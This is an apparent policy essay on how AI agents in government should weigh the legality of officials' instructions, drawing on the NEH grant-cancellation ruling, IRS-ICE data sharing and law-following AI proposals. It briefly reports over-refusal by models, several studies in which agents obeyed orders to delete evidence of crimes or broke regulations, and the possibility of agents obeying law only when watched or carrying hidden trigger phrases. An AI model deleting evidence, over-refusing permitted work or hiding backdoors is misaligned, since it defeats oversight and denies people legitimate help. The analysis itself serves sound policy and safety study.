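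Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets used to select grants for cancellation. Nobody told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald emailed Fox that there was no justification for canceling projects whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then sent the termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

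On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the scholarly societies, authors and other grant recipients who had sued. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because officials had punished disfavored viewpoints and a perceived association with the Biden administration. She held that they also violated equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants, and that no statute gave DOGE the power to cancel NEH grants. The government could not blame ChatGPT for the discrimination, McMahon wrote, because once officials had adopted its answers, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

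The case is only indirect evidence about presuming legality, because nobody told ChatGPT to cancel anything or asked it whether the cancellations were lawful. A student could innocently have asked the same question about the same project, so a model that checked each message separately for illegality would have found nothing to refuse. This is a serious weakness in any safeguard that checks requests one at a time, because an official can divide an unlawful job into harmless-looking pieces.

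An agent running the whole project would have had much more information. The humanities statute gives the chairperson authority over grants and directs the agency to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities. The President's orders gave DOGE an advisory role, but McDonald wrote in an email that DOGE was making the decisions. An agent that presumed only that the proper officer had approved the notices would have been wrong, because McDonald's signature concealed who had decided. This is the kind of presumption courts make most readily. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved quickly to stop employees "dragging their feet on cancellations", which supports the worry that officials in a hurry will prefer a tool that does not object.

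Judicial review worked, but McMahon had to look beyond the government's initial account. The government first gave her 27 documents as the full record of its decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. She then thought the challengers would probably win on free speech, but not on their claim that DOGE had acted without authority. She later ordered the government to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed how Fox had chosen the grants. If McMahon had applied the usual presumption that an agency's record is complete, she might never have learned that officials used AI.

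McMahon's ruling also came 13 months after the cancellations. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing a book about a temple theft, had a $60,000 grant for a year that ended on April 30, 2026, a week before the judgment. McMahon declared the cancellations void but did not order immediate payment.

Record-keeping is more encouraging for AI, because a model's work can leave a better record than a conversation between two people, provided that someone keeps it and a court can get it. Some of the officials' messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had been deleted automatically, but the spreadsheets containing ChatGPT's answers survived and became central evidence.

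### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), want agents to check legality themselves before they act. A law-following AI is loyal to the person it works for (its principal) but refuses to break the law for them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which treats the law only as a risk to its principal. A henchman would avoid crimes likely to cause its principal trouble and commit those that seemed worth the risk.

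*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) uses Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers could go to prison for obeying, a threat that Jack Goldsmith has called "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent, and one trained only to be loyal would have no other reason to refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also imagine AI henchmen at the tax agency who choose the president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a deliberate decision.

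They are right about punishment, but whether an agent hesitates depends on its training. Claude, for example, refused enough government tasks to annoy the Pentagon. Human hesitation is not very reliable either. McDonald doubted some of the cancellations but let DOGE use his name anyway. His hesitation still mattered, because his email became some of the best evidence against the government. The important difference is that a developer can remove hesitation from every copy of a model at once, whereas an official who wants a compliant workforce has to persuade, frighten or replace people one by one.

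O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund agencies to buy and run AI agents only on the condition that the agents follow the law. Before using an agent, an agency would have to show that the agent had passed a specified test. They care most about surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons, and would probably exempt harmless work such as designing leaflets for national parks. They prefer law to a developer's ethical values because elected legislators make it and courts interpret it. This partly answers the objection that a vendor's model should not govern officials, though the vendor would still train the model to apply the law.

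One older objection is that a computer cannot follow laws written in ordinary language. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan quote the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that someone would have to translate a court's order into code before a robot could obey it. Language models have largely overcome this problem because they can read a statute directly, but they still cannot tell from the statute whether the official's investigation is real.

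Legal uncertainty is a harder problem. Judge Katsas's concern about a tool that might refuse unexpectedly would apply to a law-following agent that misread the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would focus on central parts of constitutional, criminal and basic injury law rather than demand perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent take some actions that it thinks may be illegal. The address request would probably fall within this core, because willfully disclosing tax information without authority is a crime. But they leave open how much legal risk an agent should accept, and a presumption of legality would fill that gap. A law-following agent could start by presuming an instruction lawful and still refuse if there was strong enough evidence that it was unlawful.

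The word "willfully" could also make a violation hard to prove. The agent might send the addresses because it presumes that the official checked the request, while the official approves it because they assume that the agent would have refused anything illegal. A prosecutor may then struggle to prove that either had a guilty mind. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list how such mental requirements apply to AI among their open questions. They also acknowledge that an agent might obey the law only when someone is watching, or have a hidden trigger phrase that switches off its legal limits, problems that an agency's tests could miss.

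Following the law would not prevent every abuse. Amodei complained that the government could probably use purchased location data legally. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that law is an incomplete guide to right conduct and think some additional ethical limits are probably desirable. Their position is sensible, but adding those limits brings back some of the arguments about a vendor's values that they hoped to avoid.

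The most difficult question O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open is whether requiring the executive branch to use law-following agents would intrude on the President's authority to interpret the law for that branch. Executive Order 14215 already makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General controlling for employees. An agent that follows its own reading of a statute may refuse something the Attorney General has approved. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that the requirement would be constitutional, but they want an airtight case because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of executive power. The Court's later ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, makes their caution look wise.

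In reply, Congress would have a fairly strong argument that it was attaching a condition to money for software and that the President could still direct human employees to do the task. McMahon's ruling supports the related point that an executive order cannot supply power Congress withheld. Neither argument settles whose reading of the law the agent should use before a court has ruled. A law-following agent that had to accept the Attorney General's view of every unsettled question would offer protection only where a statute or court decision was already clear.

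### Full, none or sliding

An agency could have its AI agent fully presume legality and carry out any instruction from an authorized official unless it was plainly criminal. Officials would know what to expect, and no vendor could veto their instructions. This position depends heavily on officials having checked the law and on courts catching those who had not. At the tax agency, the agent would disclose the addresses despite the lawyer's memo, because matching names is not plainly criminal.

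With no presumption, the agent would have to establish that every instruction was lawful before acting on it. This is less unreasonable for software than for people, because software can read the law quickly. But the agent would often need facts that only the official could supply. Officials who had to justify hundreds of trivial requests would soon paste the same assurance into all of them, which would give the agent no useful information. Having no presumption would also give the model's own reading of the law the most influence, which is what worries the Pentagon.

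The remaining position is a presumption that weakens as the possible harm grows. The formula for when to check shows how quickly it would weaken. The ratios below are only illustrations.

| Harm of carrying out an unlawful instruction, compared with the cost of delaying a lawful one | Chance of illegality above which the agent should check | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Reformatting a public report |
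| 10 times | 9% | Sending a routine letter to one taxpayer |
| 200 times | 0.5% | Disclosing 40,000 addresses |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | Deporting someone |

Anthropic already takes roughly this approach by instructing Claude to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. The approach also fits Ullmann-Margalit's account better than the alternatives. The likelihood that an instruction is unlawful and the harm from misjudging it both vary from one instruction to the next, so a presumption of fixed strength will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

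Its main weakness is that somebody has to estimate the harm. An official could understate it, or split 40,000 names into 400 requests for 100 each. Two copies of the agent might also reach different estimates, which would make refusals hard to predict. An agency could reduce these problems by setting levels in advance, based on facts that are fairly easy to observe, such as how many people a task affects, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether someone could lose their liberty or income. The agent would have to add up related requests before choosing a level.

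On such a scale, an agent could draft a taxpayer's letter on the official's word alone. Before disclosing 40,000 addresses, it would ask which exception to tax secrecy applied and who had approved the request, even if it had never seen the lawyer's memo.

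## What evidence should rebut the presumption for AI

An agent that asks which exception to tax secrecy applies still has to judge the answer and anything else it finds in the files. The court cases suggest six kinds of evidence that could count against an official's instruction. No court has ruled on how an AI agent should weigh them, so the ratings below are a proposal. They are based on what has persuaded judges and what an agent inside an agency could check.

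### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Strength | Can the agent see it? | How easy is it to fake or hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order forbidding the act | Very strong | Usually, if it can search court records | Easy to fake as an attachment, hard to fake in the court's own records |
| A missing legal prerequisite | Strong, if the law names the prerequisite | Often, from the request itself | Easy to hide by filling in the gap |
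| A stated reason that the file or officials' public words contradict | Moderate, and stronger if the contradiction is in the file | The file, yes; public remarks only with an up-to-date search | Quotations are easy to fake, official recordings harder |
| An unexplained departure from normal procedure | Weak on its own | Yes, if it also handles the normal cases | Hard for outsiders to fake, but officials can make it routine |
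| A target chosen for speech or politics | Very strong if the official says so, moderate if the agent infers it | Rarely in the request itself | Easy to hide behind a neutral criterion |
| A request to conceal | Strong if it would keep courts, lawyers or auditors from finding out | Yes | An impostor could send one |

A court order is more than evidence that an instruction is probably unlawful, because the people it binds must obey it until a court lifts it, even if the judge was wrong. The agent therefore does not need its own view of the law, but it does need to know whether the order is still in force and whether it covers this agency and this act. That can be hard to establish quickly. Judge Boasberg gave his order about the deportation flights aloud 40 minutes before he issued it in writing, and an agent that searched the written record in between would have missed it. An official could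 also attach a forged ruling that appears to lift an order, or someone hostile to the agency could send a forged order, so the agent should check the court's own records and not rely on a copy it was given.

A dispute over tax records gives an example of a request that lacked a legal prerequisite. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That summer ICE asked for 1.28 million taxpayer records, and the IRS used a computer script to compare ICE's file with its own records, according to FedScoop. The law requires such a request to state "the name and address of the taxpayer" (JURIST, 2026). For many people ICE had given a taxpayer number, such as a Social Security number, but no proper address, and the IRS sent ICE their addresses anyway.

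Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" by disclosing information to ICE. Fortune (2026) reported that the IRS had given ICE information on 47,000 people in all, so most of the disclosures were unlawful. The IRS's chief risk and control officer told the court that the agency had followed procedures designed to ensure compliance.

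Noticing the missing address did not require examining ICE's motives, and an agent or a better script could have checked every row. The main weakness of this evidence is that an official who knows about the check can type something into the empty field. An agent could catch crude attempts, such as hundreds of people listed at one address, but not careful ones. The agent should also distinguish a form with a required field left blank from a file that merely doesn't mention a routine approval. In the second case, it is still sensible to presume, as courts long have, that somebody did the paperwork.

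Evidence that contradicts the stated reasons for an instruction is harder to judge. Kranz notes that courts look for public statements that conflict with an agency's explanation or suggest that officials had decided in advance. But politicians exaggerate, and the person who made the statement may have had no part in the decision. A dated email from the official who gave the instruction is much better evidence than a cabinet member's comment on television.

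Departures from procedure are the evidence an agent would see most often. Kranz mentions unusual speed, a thin record, sidelined experts, and career staff who object or resign. She adapted her standards from an essay by Patricia Wald, a former appeals judge, who expected government lawyers to be consistent, among other things. Kranz accepts that agencies may change course if they acknowledge and explain the change. This suggests that an AI agent could run an easy test by asking why the procedure is different this time. But if an office had skipped a step for six months, an agent that learned what was normal only from recent files could miss the departure. The agent should therefore compare requests with the agency's written rules as well as its recent practice.

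If an official asks for audits of people who criticized the President, the request itself is nearly all the evidence the agent needs, because punishing people for protected speech violates the First Amendment. Officials will more often send a list of names with a neutral explanation. The agent could then apply the stated criterion to everyone. Suppose the official says that the 50 people on a list claimed unusually large deductions. If 5,000 taxpayers claimed deductions at least as large, something else must explain why the official chose these 50. The agent can make this comparison without looking up anyone's politics, which would raise privacy problems of its own. The defendants in *Armstrong* could not make such a comparison because they didn't have the files. The official's reason might be innocent, such as a tip from an informant, so the result is a better reason to question the official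 than to refuse.

Requests to conceal need some care because official secrecy is often lawful. Investigators do not warn a suspect about a search, and judges seal warrants. Much depends on who the information would be hidden from. It is ordinary to hide a task from the person under investigation, but a request to hide it from the agency's own lawyers, its inspector general (an internal watchdog) or a judge is hard to explain innocently, and so is a request to delete the log.

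### Whether models act on what they notice

An AI agent may obey an unlawful instruction even when it sees evidence that the instruction is unlawful. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a company's chief executive told AI agents to delete messages that would reveal crimes. Each model faced the scenario ten times, and the agents obeyed in most of the runs. Amazon's Nova 2 obeyed every time, sometimes after reasoning that it was committing a crime. DeepSeek v3.2 refused once. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 always refused, as did two Claude models. Developers have since released newer models, but because the results varied so much, an agency has good reason to test any model on requests to conceal evidence before relying on it.

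Models can also recognize a good reason to help and refuse anyway. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests from users for help getting around rules that did not deserve obedience, such as absurd rules or rules made by a body without authority. The models refused about 75 percent of the time. In more than half of the cases they engaged with what was wrong with the rule, but this often did not affect whether they helped. The users were private individuals, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of how models would behave in government work. The gap between a model's reasoning and its behavior is more relevant, since an agent might accurately describe a legal defect in its log and then ignore it, or explain why a request was lawful and then refuse it.

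An agency could write the six kinds of evidence into its agent's instructions, but should not expect that to be enough. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as company purchasing chatbots that were given a regulation to follow. Under identical conditions, the most compliant model followed the regulation 46 percentage points more often than the least compliant. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalties were low or the wording did not sound like a command. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would break the regulation.

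### Three thresholds on the same facts

Suppose the tax agency's agent has read the lawyer's memo against disclosing the 40,000 addresses. The official replies that the lawyer misunderstood the investigation but offers no documents. After weighing everything, the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that the disclosure would be unlawful.

The agent sends the addresses under a test of obvious illegality, like the one in military law, because the instruction does not look criminal. It stops under a "more likely than not" test, and probably sends them under the courts' "clear evidence" test. Courts have not quantified clear evidence, and lawyers disagree about how demanding it is. A brief for executive branch officials, cited by Gavoor and Platt, argued that it is quite different from the stricter-sounding "clear and convincing evidence". For illustration, this section takes it to mean a 75 percent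 chance that the instruction is unlawful.

Sending the addresses at 60 percent would be a bad decision if a wrongful disclosure is 200 times as harmful as a day's delay. A judge reviewing a completed act may reasonably require clear evidence, but the agent has not acted yet and can usually wait.

The test of obvious illegality has a different problem. What is obvious depends on what the observer knows, so the test is not really a point on the same scale. A tax specialist who saw the blank addresses in ICE's request could have been almost certain that the disclosure was unlawful, while a clerk might have noticed nothing. If "obvious" means obvious to a clerk, the agent would have to ignore things it knows, but if it means obvious to something that has read the whole tax code, the test becomes much stricter than its name suggests.

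The "more likely than not" test fits best when harm is hard to undo, but it gives much weight to the agent's own reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an agent could decide whether an act is legal. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, but might then reach conclusions few lawyers share. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which would limit the influence of its own views by tying its judgment to an institution with authority to decide. They see difficulties with prediction too, because some rules that bind the executive branch almost never reach a court.

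If the agent asks whether a judge would uphold the disclosure, the answer may be yes simply because the presumption of regularity would lead the judge to assume that the investigation was real. But the agent may have seen a memo that the judge never will. It should therefore predict how a court would rule if the court knew everything the agent knows. O'Keefe and colleagues make the related point that an agent must not count on hiding evidence from the court.

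An agency can set different thresholds for different actions by the agent. In a sensible arrangement, the agent would ask questions when there was even a low chance of illegality, such as 0.5 percent for the 40,000 addresses. If the instruction still looked more likely illegal than not after the answers, the agent would stop and send the problem to the agency's lawyers. If a named lawyer who had seen the evidence then approved the task in writing, the agent would need clear evidence to keep refusing. The agent would refuse an obviously illegal instruction at once, whoever had approved it.

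This arrangement lets accountable people settle most doubtful questions, and it creates a record for a later lawsuit. It works poorly when the lawyer approves whatever a superior wants. In *J.G.G.*, senior Justice Department officials advised that the transfer of the Venezuelans could proceed. In such a case, the agent should treat a court order as clear evidence, stop despite the advice, and ask the agency to have the judge clarify the order.

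Any of these thresholds will produce some wrong refusals and some wrong disclosures. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, suggest that people's acceptance of law-following AI may depend significantly on how well developers manage this tradeoff. Questions and referrals should help, because an unnecessary question does far less harm than a wrong refusal.

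### Why the starting chance matters

To estimate the chance that an instruction is unlawful, the agent needs to know both how strong the evidence is and how often instructions of this kind are unlawful. Nobody has measured that frequency for any agency, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 instructions is unlawful, so that 100,000 instructions include 100 unlawful ones and 99,900 lawful ones. If a critical legal memo turns up in 40 percent of the unlawful cases and 2 percent of the lawful ones, the agent will find one in 40 unlawful cases and 1,998 lawful ones. Such a memo is 20 times as likely when the instruction is unlawful, but the chance that an instruction with one is unlawful is still 40 out of 2,038, or about 2 percent.

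If 1 in 20 of the 100,000 instructions is unlawful, 5,000 are unlawful and 95,000 are lawful. The same kind of memo would turn up in 2,000 of the unlawful cases and 1,900 of the lawful ones, so an instruction with such a memo has about a 51 percent chance of being unlawful.

The calculation is easier with odds. The new odds of illegality are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If the starting odds are 1 to 19 and the evidence has a strength of 20, the new odds are 20 to 19, slightly above even. The last two columns of the table give the strength of evidence needed to reach each threshold.

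| Share of instructions that are unlawful | Chance after evidence 20 times as likely under illegality | Strength needed to reach 50% | Strength needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 999 times | 2,997 times |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 99 times | 297 times |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 19 times | 57 times |

Forfeiture matters because it changes the starting chance that an instruction is unlawful. In the first agency, an agent that refused whenever it found such a memo would be wrong 98 times out of 100. In the last, an agent that carried on despite the memo would do something unlawful about half the time. People who agree about what a memo proves can therefore disagree about what the agent should do, if they disagree about how often the government breaks the law.

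The starting chance that an instruction is unlawful matters less for the most dangerous tasks. With 40,000 addresses at stake, the agent should ask questions whether that chance is 2 percent or 51 percent, since both are far above the 0.5 percent threshold for checking. For a routine letter to one taxpayer, where the threshold is 9 percent, the agent would send the letter at 2 percent and check at 51 percent. Forfeiture would thus mainly affect whether an agent checks low-stakes work and whether it refuses a request outright. An agency worried about arguments over trust could avoid many of them by having its agent check every high-stakes request, whoever is president.

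Several pieces of evidence can overcome a low starting chance that an instruction is illegal, but only if they are independent. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000, two independent pieces of evidence, each 20 times as likely to appear if the instruction is illegal as if it is legal, raise it to about 29 percent. A third such piece raises it to 89 percent. If the agent finds the lawyer's memo, a news story about the memo and an angry email quoting the story, these count as one piece of evidence because the story and the email both derive from the memo.

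### Carrying distrust forward

Within a single job, an agent should remember what it has learned. If an official claims that a judge approved the investigation on March 3 and the court has no such order, the agent should check that official's next request more carefully. An agent without this memory would let people try different explanations until one worked.

An AI agent should have a firmer basis than its own impressions before it distrusts a whole office. Judge Kollar-Kotelly's finding is a good example, because she made it after the IRS had admitted the relevant facts. The finding justifies checking each row of ICE's later requests for addresses, but it is a poor reason to doubt a request from the Coast Guard, even though both belong to the Department of Homeland Security. It is also as much evidence about the IRS's checking as about ICE's honesty, so a cautious agency might respond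 by improving its own procedures.

Distrust of a whole administration is the riskiest kind for an agent to form on its own. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions by recent administrations from -5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States. The average was +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, -0.67 for those of Trump's first term and -2.95 for those of his second. All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order.

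These are judgments about policy, not legality, and they do not prove bias, since some actions may have had worse effects than others. But if such opinions influenced an agent's initial estimate of whether an instruction is lawful, the agent would treat identical requests for addresses differently under different presidents. Buying a model from another company might not help, because the configurations agreed so closely.

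Models' opinions about legal questions vary more. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports models' hypothetical votes in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. Some models were near the center, while the most liberal were further left than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. This is another reason to have an agent predict what courts will do rather than vote as if it were a judge.

An agent could also mistake accusations for findings. During the dispute over Lisa Cook, The Volokh Conspiracy compared the accusation that Trump wanted an excuse to fire her with the accusation that the Biden administration had wanted Trump indicted. Opponents will accuse any administration of hiding its real motives. An agent that counted accusations in the news would mostly measure how much coverage each dispute received.

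Outdated training data adds to the problem. A model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 would have no information about Kollar-Kotelly's finding the next month or *Trump v. Cook* in June unless it looked them up. An agent trained in 2028 might judge the officials of an administration that took office in January 2029 by their predecessors' record, good or bad. Agencies may not notice when a model's knowledge changes. Vasilyev found that Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff but gave August 2026 on six days, and its scores changed on exactly those days. He identified three changes to the chatbot services during the month, which were barely visible in the interface or not visible at all. An agency that buys a fixed version of a model would have less of this trouble than users of a consumer chatbot.

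Users could also exploit an agent's distrust. An official who wanted to obstruct a rival office could tell the agent that the office had lied to a court. A person under investigation could put the same claim in a document the agent would later read. Others might tell the agent that the people responsible for past abuses had all left, in order to win back trust they had not earned. An agent that updated its view of the government from such conversations would be easy to manipulate in either direction.

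An agent may also learn to distrust the wrong thing. The workshop proceedings describe a model that refuses a man's request it would accept from a woman, because it has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women. A government AI agent could similarly learn to distrust a regional office because its staff write badly. Nobody would have told it to, and its users might not notice for months.

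Keeping the record of trust outside the agent would be safer. An inspector general could list the offices and types of request that need extra checks, citing a court judgment or an audit for each entry. The agent could read the list but not change it. Each entry would expire after, say, two years unless new evidence justified renewing it, so an office would know how to regain trust. Gavoor and Platt objected that nobody had explained how to do so, which was one of their better arguments against forfeiture in court.

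This arrangement gives up some useful information. If an administration issued unlawful instructions 50 times as often as its predecessor, an agent that knew this and ignored it would make avoidable mistakes. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, so the list might be shortest when it is most needed. Congress could help by requiring the extra checks for certain tasks under every administration. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a single trial judge might be able to change how every law-following agent reads the law. They suggest having a randomly chosen panel of judges decide such questions, and a panel would also be a better source than one judge for a finding that a whole department is untrustworthy.

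### Four instructions

The table applies the three thresholds to four instructions. The last column gives the AI's response under the arrangement proposed here, in which it first asks questions, then refers the instruction to lawyers, and refuses if the evidence is strong enough.

| Instruction | Obvious illegality | Clear evidence | More likely than not | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
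| A routine data match with some required addresses missing | Sends everything | Holds back the incomplete rows | Holds back the incomplete rows | Process the complete rows and return the rest |
| An act that a court has forbidden | Stops if the order is plain | Stops | Stops | Stop and alert the agency's lawyers |
| An order whose stated purpose an official has publicly contradicted | Goes ahead | Probably goes ahead | Depends on the likely real purpose | Ask, do only what can be undone, and do not repeat the disputed reason |
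| An audit list of political opponents | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse and report it |

In the routine match, most of the instruction might be lawful, and the danger comes from how the agent carries it out. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests for this problem with harmless-looking requests that an agent can fulfil either legally or illegally, including some about personal data. The tax agency's agent should first check that the law allows this kind of match, then match the rows that meet the statute's conditions and tell the official which ones do not. The official could then supply the missing addresses, and the agent would check whether they looked genuine. Refusing the whole job over a few blank fields would be excessive, but if most of the file were incomplete, the agent should ask whether the requesting office understood the law at all.

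For the forbidden act, suppose the official asks for the same match after a court has blocked the IRS's arrangement with ICE, as a judge did in November 2025. Three months later, the official could have cited an appeals court in Washington that had read the tax statute, in a separate lawsuit, to allow the IRS to share addresses, according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. An agent that asked only what the law probably permitted might have gone ahead. But a favorable ruling in one case does not lift an order in another, so the agent should have stopped until a court changed the November order.

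The agent's caution would have proved right. In September 2026 a unanimous appeals court panel upheld the block (Bramwell 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*), finding that the arrangement probably violated the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*). Stopping would have been correct even if the panel had ruled the other way, because the order was binding in the meantime. It would be harder for the agent to tell whether an order covered a slightly different request, such as one from another agency that planned to pass the addresses to ICE. It should send that question to its own agency's lawyers and disclose nothing while it waits.

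The third instruction is the most difficult. Imagine that a department tells its agent to prepare layoff notices for 1,000 employees, giving efficiency as the reason, a week after the department's head said on television that the aim was to close the department. The remark casts doubt on the official reason, but the layoffs could be lawful even if that reason is false. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that efficiency is not the real reason, and a 50 percent chance that the layoffs are unlawful if it is not. Suppose also that the layoffs are lawful if efficiency is the real reason. The overall chance of illegality is then 40 percent, which is too low for a refusal under the "more likely than not" test but far too high to ignore.

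The agent should ask the official to explain the remark and have the department's lawyers review the answer. Meanwhile it could draft the notices, since nobody loses a job because of an unsent draft. It should not write a statement for a court asserting that efficiency was the purpose, because it would be vouching for something it thinks is probably false. If the lawyers approve the layoffs knowing about the contradiction, the agent should generally carry them out and keep the exchange in its log. Some people will think this too deferential, given how much harm a layoff can do, but the employees would know they had lost their jobs and could sue, unlike the people whose addresses the agent disclosed, and the log would give them evidence of what the department knew.

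The audit list is an easy case if the official describes it honestly. An instruction to find the President's leading critics and select them for audit fails every test, and no assurance from a superior should change that. Section 7217 of the federal tax code also makes it a crime for the President, the Vice President, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees who get such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. The statute does not mention AI agents, so the agency should set up its agent to send the report automatically.

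A disguised version would be much harder to catch. The official might request audits of 50 named people, citing their deductions, or spread the names over several weeks among hundreds of ordinary ones. The agent would have to review the requests together, check who else meets the stated criterion, and ask why these people were chosen first. If the official could not explain the selection, the agent could offer to choose the audits by applying the criterion to all taxpayers. An official with an honest purpose would lose very little by accepting.
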